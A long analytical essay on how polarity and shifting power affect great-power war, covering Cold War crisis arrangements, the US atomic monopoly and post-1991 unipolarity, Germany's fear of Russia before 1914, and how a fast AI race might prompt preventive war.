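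The two navies also met every year to discuss complaints. In 1980 American officials considered postponing the meeting because Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed an American landing ship in the Barents Sea. A legal adviser argued that the meeting existed to deal with such complaints, and the delegation went (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, reported that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped." In return, the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

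The agreement survived a harder test that September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007. Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery effort. The US Pacific Fleet's commander invoked the agreement and told the Soviets to "cut it out", and they did, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). But the rules covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

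### Spheres of influence and control over allies

In Europe each superpower largely left the other's half alone. By 1961 between 2.8 and 4 million East Germans had fled to the West, many through Berlin, and Khrushchev let the East German government build a wall across the city. Kennedy had said privately that he could get NATO to defend West Berlin but not East Berlin. He accepted the wall because the alternative was a fight that NATO planned to win with nuclear weapons. Morgan considers that decision wise. The Helsinki Final Act, signed by 35 states in 1975, declared Europe's frontiers inviolable.

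The arrangement needed a dividing line that both sides could recognise, and in Europe that line followed the positions of their armies in 1945. Cuba was dangerous partly because it had become a Soviet ally on the American side of any such line. The arrangement also left people under governments they had not chosen. The United States did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968.

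Allies could upset this by starting a war of their own. In November 1962 the Soviet Union planned to train Cubans to use the battlefield nuclear weapons remaining in Cuba and then hand them over. *Looking Back at the Cuban Missile Crisis* (The World, 2013) reports that Khrushchev changed his mind and withdrew them over Castro's vigorous objections. He could do so because Soviet troops still held the weapons. Kennedy had ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe that June, also to keep control of them, and in 1968 the superpowers jointly sponsored a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers had less control over allies that could fight with their own forces, as Johnson found with Israel in 1967.

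### A false alarm in 1983

Despite these arrangements, there was an alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after KAL 007 was shot down. Data from Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

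A secure second-strike force should make such moments less dangerous, because leaders who are sure they can retaliate later do not have to act on a warning. Soviet leaders in 1983 were less sure, and their doctrine allowed them to launch before American missiles landed.

### Why there was no war

The Cold War peace of about forty years may not need a special explanation. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, counted the years that each pair of great powers had spent at peace since 1816, a total of 2,660. About a third of those years began a peaceful run of at least 42 years, so Siverson and Ward concluded that the Cold War peace was not especially rare. By contrast, the political scientist Jack Levy estimated from five centuries of experience that the probability of so long a gap between great-power wars was about 0.005.

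That third can't be read as the chance that two enemies will avoid war for 42 years, because the runs overlap and many of them come from long friendships. The United States and Britain alone account for 62 runs. Siverson and Ward answer that Britain and France also had arms races and invasion scares during 125 years without a war. They add that the Korean War was a great-power war if China was a great power by 1950, although anyone who counts only two poles has to exclude it.

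If the peace does need explaining, Waltz's point that two dominant powers depend little on allies fits the end of the Cuban crisis, which Kennedy and Khrushchev settled without giving Castro a veto. But the United States compromised despite its large lead in nuclear weapons, which is easier to explain by fear of even a few Soviet warheads. Kupchan (2022), in *Bipolarity is Back*, treats the two causes as working together, since a single main rival is easier to predict and second-strike forces make both sides cautious. The crisis was also about nuclear weapons, so they cannot simply be credited with ending it.

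Revulsion at major war may have mattered too. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people between 1941 and 1945, and its leaders might have avoided another such war even if nuclear weapons had not existed. Yet most of Europe felt the same revulsion after 1918, and one government that did not share it was still able to start the next war. The superpowers were also fairly satisfied with their borders. Neither claimed the other's heartland, and the Soviet Union had gained a belt of dependent states to its west. This satisfaction helps explain why Europe was quiet after 1961, but not why Khrushchev took such a risk in Cuba.

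Luck is hard to dismiss as an explanation, because a fairly dangerous system could easily have produced the same peaceful record as a safe one. If the risk of war had been 2% every year, the chance of getting through 42 years without one would have been 0.98 to the power of 42, or about 43%. At 1% it would have been 66%, and at 5% still 12%.

The Cold War alone cannot separate these explanations because the supposed causes arrived together. By 1950 there were two dominant powers, both had the bomb, the world war was a fresh memory and Europe was divided. These conditions lasted for decades. A proper comparison would need a similar rivalry without nuclear weapons, or several nuclear rivals of equal strength. Changes within the Cold War offer some evidence. Burr and Kimball (2022) note in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that explicit nuclear threats and raised alerts became rare after 1962. Since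 the number of poles stayed the same, this suggests that leaders learned from the Cuban missile crisis. But Soviet forces also became harder to destroy in those years, which could explain the decline too.

### What the peace cost

The wars in Korea and Vietnam each killed more than a million people. Leffler writes in *Think Again* that the United States routinely took preventive action in the Third World against real and imagined threats. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for nine years. Smaller countries that wanted good relations with both sides often had to choose between them, and Lind told Kot in the interview *Jennifer Lind* that this process could be violent.

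By the mid-1980s the superpowers had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. The arms race strained the Soviet Union more, because by Lind's figures the Soviet economy even at its peak was about 44% the size of the American one.

The political scientist Barry Posen, quoted by Lind, called bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction". He thought superpowers become obsessed with each other's actions and with keeping a favourable balance of economic, military and technological power. Waltz expected overreaction mostly to waste money, but the American missiles in Turkey suggest that it can do more harm. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States sent 105 missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey to reassure its allies. The fifteen in Turkey were obsolete and vulnerable, but they infuriated Khrushchev and strengthened his case for putting Soviet missiles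 in Cuba.

### What each mechanism required

| Mechanism | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Second-strike forces | Weapons that an attacker cannot find or destroy all at once; slow change in the means of finding them; orders that still reach surviving crews |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and arms limits | Countable weapons; large sites that take years to build |
| Verification | Known facilities; no concealment from satellites; inspectors for whatever satellites miss |
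| Hotline | Leaders who want a way out and control their own forces; enough time to exchange messages |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | Crews under state command; recognisable dangerous acts; regular meetings about complaints |
| Spheres of influence | A line that both sides recognise; willingness to abandon people beyond it |
| Control over allies | State control of nuclear weapons and the technology to make them; allies that depend on their protector |

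## One superpower: the United States in 1945–49 and after 1991

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so those years show how much a country could gain from being the only owner of a revolutionary weapon. Monteiro does not count the late 1940s as unipolar, because the Soviet army was the strongest force on the Eurasian landmass, which offset other kinds of American power. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States was the only superpower, and the years that followed show what happened when one country led in nearly everything.

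### The atomic monopoly

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than most people knew. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948. A team of about forty specialists needed two days to assemble one of the early bombs, and the air force had only about thirty aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied the war plan, which called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

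The American government first tried to trade its nuclear monopoly for a system of international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect all countries, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before any inspections. Each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons and the knowledge to make more. The commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the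 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

The monopoly did not stop Stalin from taking risks either. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year. In July the Americans also sent B-29s to Britain, the type of plane that had bombed Hiroshima, although none of those sent could carry an atomic bomb. Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the supply planes, perhaps partly because Stalin feared the bomb. But he had good reasons to avoid any war with the United States so soon after the last one, and the airlift's success is enough to explain why he lifted the blockade in May 1949. Despite the monopoly, many American politicians feared that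 the Soviet Union could come to dominate all of Europe and Asia, according to E-International Relations.

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman's government never adopted such a policy, and in 1950 it explicitly rejected preventive war, which means starting a war now for fear of being weaker later. Many officials thought starting a war would be wrong. Such a war would also have been hard to win, because American planners did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were and could not protect Western Europe from the Soviet army. The American arsenal grew quickly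 after 1948, but by the time it was large enough to make such a war easier to win, the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending an American monopoly that had lasted four years. The CIA had judged mid-1953 the most likely date, and Groves had spoken of a lead of up to twenty years. Soviet scientists had help from spies inside the American project, and their first bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The monopoly may have given Western Europeans the confidence to rebuild and to join the United States in NATO in April 1949, but it did not let the United States control Soviet behaviour or the spread of the weapon.

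### Wohlforth's argument for a peaceful unipolar world

After 1991 American strength had no such gaps. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, calculated that the United States was about to spend more on defence than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined, using only 3.5% of its GDP. The American economy was twice the size of Japan's, the second largest. Earlier leading powers had been strong on land or at sea, but not both. At its height in the nineteenth century, Britain led the world in trade and naval power, but France and Russia each spent more on their armed forces and had more soldiers.

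Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a lead of this kind is both durable and peaceful. He considers contests for first place a main cause of great wars, and in his view a government will start one only if it has some chance of winning. When one state is far ahead in every kind of strength, no other government can sensibly adopt a policy that depends on defeating it, so none challenges it.

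Wohlforth thinks that once power is concentrated enough in one state, balancing against it takes more effort than any government will make. A single challenger would alarm its neighbours long before it caught up. If China or Russia had tried to match the United States in the 1990s, Japan or Germany would have felt threatened before the United States, which was protected by two oceans. In a coalition, each member would prefer to leave the effort to the others. Several of the most likely members were also American allies and would have had to give up the benefits of that alliance. Brooks and Wohlforth add that the coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler stopped states that were still rising. They know of no case in which weaker powers united to topple an established leader.

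A large lead should also reduce miscalculation. If nobody is trying to balance the leader, states have less need to guess who will join which coalition, a problem Waltz associated with multipolarity, and less reason to enter arms races. Wohlforth also thought that local quarrels would be easier to settle, because there is little doubt about who will win once the leader takes a side. The leader has the means and the motive to maintain alliances that spare countries such as Germany and Japan from arming against their neighbours. Wohlforth therefore considered American withdrawal, rather than a foreign challenge, the main threat to the arrangement.

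One objection was that the United States did not get its way often enough to count as a sole superpower. The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought a unipolar power should be able to settle important international issues alone. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that nobody had applied this test to earlier great powers. Ikenberry and colleagues likewise distinguish polarity, which is about resources, from influence. By the same reasoning, evidence of a huge American lead in resources does not show that the lead kept the peace.

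### The balance that did not arrive

In 1993 Waltz and the American political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would soon emerge and make the world multipolar. Layne expected this to happen between 2000 and 2010. They argued that a great concentration of power worries other states whatever its owner intends, so those states will arm themselves or form alliances until they restore a balance. The columnist Krauthammer, who had coined the phrase "the unipolar moment" in 1990, thought it would take longer, "perhaps another generation or so", for the United States to have equals again.

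For the first decade the evidence supported Wohlforth. Most major powers cut their military budgets after 1991, as Wohlforth showed in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002), and their spending stayed historically low from 1995 to 2000. Russia and China announced a "strategic partnership", but Brooks and Wohlforth point out that it involved arms sales and no commitment that required significant sacrifice. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, moved closer to Washington after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

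In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admitted that his prediction and Waltz's had been wrong, and gave three reasons. They had overlooked how strongly other states would be drawn to align with the United States as well as against it. They had not foreseen that internal problems would limit what Russia, China, Germany and Japan could do. And they had not understood that it is harder to balance against an established leader than against a rising one. Wohlforth's side had made much the same point about established leaders.

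Layne still thought the logic was right, and argued that balancing was taking new forms. States could use diplomacy and international law to obstruct the leader, which scholars call *soft balancing*. They could catch up economically before building up their armed forces, as he thought China was doing. Or they could build enough military strength to run an independent foreign policy, even though they did not expect the leader to attack them, which he called *leash-slipping*. States do pursue such policies, but if balancing includes diplomatic obstruction and economic growth, it is hard to imagine a world without it. Waltz's defence was that his theory could better predict what would happen than when. That protects the theory from refutation, but a government can't use it to tell whether other states will balance within five years or fifty.

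Krauthammer's forecast has proved the most accurate, if China now counts as a pole. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), still saw a single superpower, with China in a class of its own between the United States and everyone else. Toft (2025) thinks the American position is eroding, and scholars still disagree about this. Waltz and Layne expected several new great powers to end unipolarity. Even if it has ended, it did not end that way, since neither Germany nor Japan became a great power. China rose mainly through economic growth, much of it from trade with the United States and its allies, rather than through a coalition against the United States. Wohlforth was therefore right that other states would do little to balance against the United States, but a rival can catch up without such balancing.

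### Monteiro: peace at the top, war below

Monteiro accepts that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, but thinks Wohlforth overlooked wars involving *minor powers*. *Major powers* such as Russia, China and India are fairly safe because they can deter the leader, usually with nuclear weapons, but minor powers cannot. Most minor powers accept the leader's wishes, but some have a quarrel with one of its regional allies or find the existing order intolerable. Monteiro calls these states "recalcitrant".

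In a bipolar world, a state that defied one superpower could look to the other for protection, though this endangered everyone because a local dispute could grow into a confrontation between the superpowers. A unipolar world has no second superpower to turn to. After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "we don't have a patron anymore" and said that with Soviet backing none of it would have happened. Serbia counted on Russia during the war over Kosovo in 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

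A state in this position has to protect itself, and the surest way is to get nuclear weapons. The leader wants to prevent that, because a nuclear-armed opponent is almost impossible to coerce or overthrow. The weaker state fears that giving up its weapons programme will leave it helpless, and the leader has a motive to start a preventive war before the programme succeeds.

How often this leads to war, and who fights, depends on the leader's strategy. Monteiro describes three.

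- **Defensive dominance** means preserving existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power. Monteiro thinks that the United States did this in most regions from 1990 to 2001. War can still start when a weaker state arms itself out of fear, or misjudges how much change the leader will tolerate, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.
- **Offensive dominance** means changing the existing order in the leader's favour. The United States did this in the Middle East after the attacks of September 2001, and invaded Iraq in 2003. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told their American counterparts that they had nuclear weapons.
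- **Disengagement** means leaving other regions to themselves. The leader fights fewer wars, but regional powers are freer to fight one another.

Disengagement keeps the leader out of war only if it is complete. If the United States left some regions and stayed in others, or kept some of its alliances, weaker states everywhere would still have to prepare for its return. Monteiro says the United States has never disengaged completely, so there is no direct test. Kupchan, in *Hollow Hegemony or Stable Multipolarity?* (2002), thought Europe could cope with an American withdrawal because France and Germany had reconciled, but East Asia could not because China and Japan had not. Africa offers a partial test, since by Monteiro's account the United States largely left it alone after withdrawing from Somalia in 1994. The armies of more than half a dozen African states joined the war that began in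 Congo in 1998. But the United States had not kept the peace there before 1994 either, so its absence may have made little difference.

A superpower busy with one conflict may also lose control elsewhere. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought over the Kargil area of Kashmir in 1999 while the United States was at war over Kosovo. Monteiro treats this as support for his theory, though he acknowledges that Pakistan had been planning the operation for years and that the timing may be a coincidence.

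### Counting the wars

Monteiro supports the argument with figures for three periods. A "great-power year" is one year for one great power, so a calendar year with five great powers counts as five. The last column shows his count of wars divided by the number of calendar years.

| Period | Share of great-power years spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Wars per great-power year | Wars per calendar year |
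|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar, 1816–1945 | 18% | 33 | 4.2% | 0.25 |
| Bipolar, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3 | 3.4% | 0.07 |
| Unipolar, 1990–2011 | 59% | 4 | 18.2% | 0.18 |

On Monteiro's measures, unipolarity looks far more warlike than anything before it. The first two decades of unipolarity made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war. In the last column, unipolarity falls between the other two systems. A war involving a great power began about every four years in the multipolar period, every five and a half years in the unipolar period and every fifteen years in the bipolar period. The measures differ because a unipolar world has only one great power to divide the wars among. Monteiro's figures are therefore a good guide to how often a great power can expect to be fighting, but not to how often the world will see a war.

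The 59% also depends on very few events. Eleven of the thirteen war years come from Afghanistan, where the United States went to war after a terrorist attack by al-Qaeda, which was not a state. Leaving out Afghanistan would lower the total only to ten years, because the war in Iraq covers eight of the same years. Two decisions by one administration therefore account for most of the result, and another president might have decided differently.

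Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" He argued that by almost any other standard, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and a person's chance of dying in one, the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. He also noted that well over 90% of the casualties and costs of America's wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents after the original governments had fallen. Monteiro's theory is about states' incentives, and it is unclear how it explains those long campaigns.

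Wohlforth also objected that Monteiro had not made a proper comparison. If weaker states suffer from having no superpower to protect them, they should have been safer when they had one. But promises of protection are often unreliable, and many scholars think that superpower sponsorship made regional wars during the Cold War much deadlier. Wohlforth thought the United States might learn from Iraq, just as it had moved from direct intervention to proxy wars and covert operations after Vietnam. Monteiro expected the fighting to continue for as long as American predominance did.

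Wohlforth conceded that his theory had explained peace among the major powers only by assuming that the United States would choose to protect the most important regions, and that it had said little about wars involving weaker states. The second gap is serious. In 1999 he had noted that his argument was weaker where a major power quarrels with a smaller country that has no close ties to the United States. Even close ties may not prevent war. American forces had trained Georgia's army before Russia went to war with Georgia in 2008, but the United States had made no commitment to defend the country.

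Monteiro doubts that anyone can separate the effect of unipolarity from other causes, so the low death toll does not settle the matter in Wohlforth's favour. Nuclear weapons had discouraged wars between major powers since before 1991, and the United States had designed its forces to keep casualties low. Wohlforth has the better case on how violent the world was, but Monteiro's mechanism explains why the United States was so often involved in the violence that remained.

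### What a peaceful sole power needs

Wohlforth's theory requires a lead in every important kind of strength. The atomic monopoly did not give the United States such a lead, because Stalin could counter American bombs by threatening Western Europe. When a state leads in only one field, its rivals can compete in others and have a reason to try to close the gap.

Other governments also have to be able to see the lead. Fleets, budgets and factories are fairly visible, and the Gulf War publicly demonstrated American weapons. In the late 1940s secrecy helped the United States by hiding how few bombs it had, but a rival that cannot measure a lead may underestimate it as easily as overestimate it. Even when governments can see how strong a country is, they cannot tell from its strength what it will do. Saddam Hussein could easily have learned that the United States was stronger than Iraq, but he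 misjudged whether it would fight for Kuwait. American leaders were themselves undecided at first, and Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, reportedly helped to persuade President George H. W. Bush to fight. A large lead removes most doubt about who would win a war, but it may increase doubt about whether there will be one, because the stronger country is free to fight or stay out.

Restraint is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody can enforce it. Monteiro and Layne both doubt Wohlforth's assumption that the leader would mostly defend an order that already suited it. Monteiro points out that a state with no equal has few outside limits on its ambitions, and Layne notes that the American security strategy of 2002 aimed to leave others without hope of "surpassing, or equaling" American power. Even sincere restraint may not reassure a weak state, which also has to consider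 the leader's next government. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 American and other NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that the United States can keep its military lead for a long time only if it stays engaged abroad and accepts the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. He expects that it would still fight frequent wars.

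## A declining power facing a rising one: Germany and Russia before 1914

Monteiro thought the United States should accept the growth of its competitors, but governments find this hard when they expect a competitor to overtake them, as German leaders expected Russia to do before 1914. The number of great powers in Europe had not changed since 1871, but their relative strength had. Two theories explain the timing of major wars by such shifts. In A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, the danger comes from a dissatisfied state that is catching up with the strongest one, whereas in Dale Copeland's dynamic differentials theory it comes from a strong state that expects to fall behind.

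### What German leaders expected

Russia lost a war to Japan in 1905 and rebuilt its army quickly. Its economy was growing fast, and France lent it money for railways towards the German border. A programme adopted in 1914 was to enlarge Russia's peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. Russia had about 170 million people to Germany's 67 million, so Germany could not match its numbers for long.

The railways mattered because of Germany's war plan. The general staff meant to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its full army to the frontier, and then turn east. Faster Russian mobilisation would leave less time to defeat France. In 1913 the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, cancelled the alternative plan for a campaign mainly in the east. After that, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Germany could not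 fight Russia without fighting France first.

In May 1914 Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that "to wait any longer meant a diminishing of our chances", because Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. A few weeks later he told the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would complete its armaments within two or three years. In a 1994 article, excerpted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, Ferguson argues that Moltke won over the Kaiser and the civilian ministers that summer by convincing them that French and Russian rearmament would put Germany at its enemies' mercy within a few years.

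German generals had argued this way before. Moltke's uncle, also chief of staff, asked Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887. Alfred von Schlieffen asked for one in 1905, when Russia was at its weakest, and probably lost his job for it. The politicians refused every time, so the generals' fear of Russia cannot by itself explain why Germany went to war in 1914.

The occasion for war came on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised Austria-Hungary full support against Serbia, which Russia was likely to defend. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later.

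### How far fear drove the decision

Most historians accept that German leaders worried about Russia, but they disagree about whether this worry made the leaders choose a European war or only made them more willing to risk one.

1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* traces how historians' explanations of the war changed. Pierre Renouvin, writing in the 1920s and 1930s, stressed that Berlin and Vienna were willing to risk war and that the Germans believed it was inevitable. Luigi Albertini thought the politicians hoped for a local war against Serbia but accepted the risk of a larger one, and placed the final responsibility on the German planners whose mobilisation schedule made war certain. In 1945 A. J. P. Taylor argued that the German elite saw a successful war as a way out of its troubles at home. Gerhard Ritter denied that Germany's political or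 military leaders had sought war, and blamed the habit of letting military plans override political judgement.

If Albertini was right, fear of Russia explains why German leaders took such a gamble, but it does not make the war a planned preventive attack. Marc Trachtenberg, however, calls it a preventive war on Germany's part. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians, his essay adds that this would not make Germany mainly responsible if its rivals thought the same way, and it finds many parallels in Russian and French thinking. If he is right, a theory based on one power's fear is too simple to explain 1914.

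The crisis of December 1912 also suggests that fear of Russia alone was not enough to make Germany go to war. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), John Röhl says that Germany had decided to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia, but that the threat of British intervention stopped it on 8 December. Austria-Hungary dropped its attack on Serbia three days later. Röhl finds it a great mystery that the same German leaders could believe, a year and a half later, that Britain would stand aside. They feared Russia throughout, but apparently they also needed to believe they could win before they would fight.

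Sources disagree about how much the arms race contributed to the war. Military Strategy Magazine disputes the common view that fear of falling behind produced both Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary and its attack on France, and attributes the arms race to the strategies the powers had chosen. 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914 Armament Policy* finds that competition between armies helped cause the war and that naval competition had a more indirect effect. The distinction matters for the two theories because Germany's naval rival was Britain, while its main worry on land was Russia.

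### Power transition theory

In his 1958 theory, Organski described the international order as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top that had shaped the rules to suit itself and its friends. States industrialise at different times, so a large latecomer can catch up with the leader through its own growth, and the leader can do little to stop it by forming alliances. The danger comes when a state that dislikes the rules reaches *parity*, which researchers usually define as 80% to 120% of the leader's strength. Below that range, the challenger would probably lose a war, and above it, the old leader can no longer resist the challenger's demands.

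Organski's view reverses the balance-of-power idea that equality deters war because neither side can expect to win. He argued that equality gives both sides a chance of winning, and that a large lead keeps the peace. Parity is dangerous only if the challenger is dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war, and Organski's followers say this was because the United States was generally content with the order Britain had built.

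Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in their 1980 book *The War Ledger*, using national product to measure strength. They found that the strongest states fought one another only in periods when one was overtaking the other, and in only about half of those periods. Their evidence covers only a handful of wars, but it suggests that overtaking is nearly necessary for a major war and far from sufficient.

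Organski and Kugler also had trouble with the timing. Organski had expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but Copeland points out in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that Organski and Kugler themselves concluded that Germany had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913 and had a significant advantage over it by 1939. They kept the idea of parity by counting allies, since both world wars began after Germany had passed Britain but before Germany's coalition had passed Britain's. Woosang Kim later found that major wars happen near equality only if the calculation includes allies. Including them preserves the statistical pattern but somewhat weakens the theory, because Organski had started from the view that internal growth matters far more than alliances.

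Copeland's main objection is that a state that is still rising has no good reason to attack, because it can get what it wants, whether security or status, more easily by waiting. One could reply that a rising state may doubt that its growth will last, or may expect the leader to attack first. But the first reply describes a state that fears decline, and the second makes the leader the likely aggressor, so both come close to Copeland's own theory.

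Copeland also objects that the theory covers only the top two states, when Germany had to think about Russia and France as well as Britain. Kugler and William Domke estimated that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined. If so, describing Germany as Britain's equal misrepresents its position. Another problem is how to measure dissatisfaction. Researchers have tried to infer it from a state's alliances or arms build-up, but if they infer it from the state having gone to war, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

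### Copeland's theory

Copeland expects the state that starts a major war to be the strongest military power and to foresee its own decline. It wants security and need not be greedy or aggressive. Because it cannot know what its rival will want in twenty years, it would rather fight while it still has the better army.

Because war is so dangerous, a state that expects to decline only a little and then level off does better to wait. Copeland distinguishes military power from economic power and from *potential* power, such as population and resources that a state has not yet turned into strength. A state that leads in all three can usually halt its decline by spending more on its army. Germany in 1914 had the strongest army in Europe but much less potential power than Russia, so more spending could only postpone its decline, which looked both deep and inevitable.

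A declining state must be stronger to risk attacking in a multipolar system than in a bipolar one. In a multipolar system, it has to expect several opponents, and beating one may leave it too exhausted to face the others. Copeland therefore thinks it will start a major war only if it has marked military superiority. In a bipolar system, it has only one major opponent, and no third great power can profit from its losses or help it close the gap later. It may then attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. Copeland's examples of wars between rough equals are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs.

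| | Power transition theory | Dynamic differentials theory |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest to start a major war | A dissatisfied rising state | The strongest military power, if it expects to decline |
| Most dangerous time | Near equality with the leader | Before the lead disappears, if the decline looks deep and inevitable |
| Germany in 1914 | Rising past Britain | About to fall behind Russia |
| Effect of the number of poles | Small | Rough equality is enough with two; marked superiority is needed with more |

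Copeland's theory fits the German evidence better. Moltke talked about Russian manpower and armaments, and wanted to fight soon because he expected Germany to be weaker later. The theory also helps to explain why German politicians refused a preventive war in 1905. Russia was then recovering from defeat, and its rise was still uncertain. By 1914 that rise had a published timetable, and Germany had just enlarged its own army.

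Copeland also argues that declining powers brought on the seven major wars before 1900 that he studies. But a study that starts from wars leaves out declining powers that stayed at peace. Britain let the United States overtake it. The Truman administration knew that its atomic monopoly would end, but it rejected preventive war. The Soviet Union declined steeply in the 1980s and did not attack, even though the system was bipolar, and Copeland thinks a declining state needs the least superiority to attack in a bipolar system.

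Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for the Soviet case, since the Soviet Union could still deter an invasion however far its economy fell behind. In Copeland's theory, leaders can weigh the risk of decline against the risk of stumbling into a war nobody chose, so a nuclear-armed state might respond to decline by taking risks in a crisis instead of launching a war. He finds that in the main crises of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its decline began the dangerous phase. But if nuclear weapons keep a declining power from starting a war, the ancient and early modern examples are a poor guide to the present.

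### How fast one state can pass another

Both theories depend on how quickly relative strength changes. Suppose a challenger has 80% of the leader's strength, and its continuously compounded annual growth rate exceeds the leader's by a constant *g*. After *t* years it has 0.8 × e^(*gt*) times the leader's strength. It reaches 120% when e^(*gt*) = 1.5, so *t* = ln(1.5)/*g*, or about 0.405/*g*. The growth rates below are hypothetical.

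| Gap in growth rates (hypothetical) | From 80% to equality | From 80% to 120% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 22 years | 41 years |
| 4 points a year | 5.6 years | 10 years |
| 10 points a year | 2.2 years | 4 years |
| 30 points a year | 9 months | 16 months |

Ordinary industrial growth can produce a four-point gap. A 30-point gap between great powers would be extraordinary, though some growth forecasts for a country that was the only one with advanced AI are about that high.

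These figures could be reassuring, because a faster transition means a shorter period of danger. If the annual risk of war near parity were 2% at either speed, the total risk would be about 18% over ten years but less than 3% over sixteen months. But if the faster transition raised the annual risk above about 14%, war would be more likely over the sixteen months than over the ten years.

It would probably rise, because governments would have less time to find out what was happening, agree on limits or build up their own forces. The talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took two and a half years, longer than the whole transition at 30 points. In Copeland's theory, a faster change also makes the expected decline look deeper, which strengthens the motive to attack.

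Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree along much the same lines in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Sarah Kreps thinks faster and more open progress towards AGI could make the world safer, because the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because it makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, but racing states usually have strong reasons for secrecy.

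The calculation also depends on AI turning quickly into national strength. A country's best model might improve enormously in a year while its factories, army and electricity supply hardly changed. If AI spread slowly through the economy, the country's rivals would have more time.

### Why AI might lead to preventive war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could go wrong in three ways: the United States could lose it, it could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI. In their view, both governments could go to war expecting to win, because AI is hard to measure. Observers can count aircraft and missiles, but their estimates of what an AI system can do are rough and often wrong. A cyberattack might also have crippled one side's forces without that side knowing.

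They could also disagree about how the balance of power would change. If AI began to improve itself quickly, one country might gain a decisive advantage before the other could respond. It might learn to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an effective missile defence, and so remove the other's ability to retaliate. A government that expected its rival to do this might attack first. Faster automated warfare could also leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

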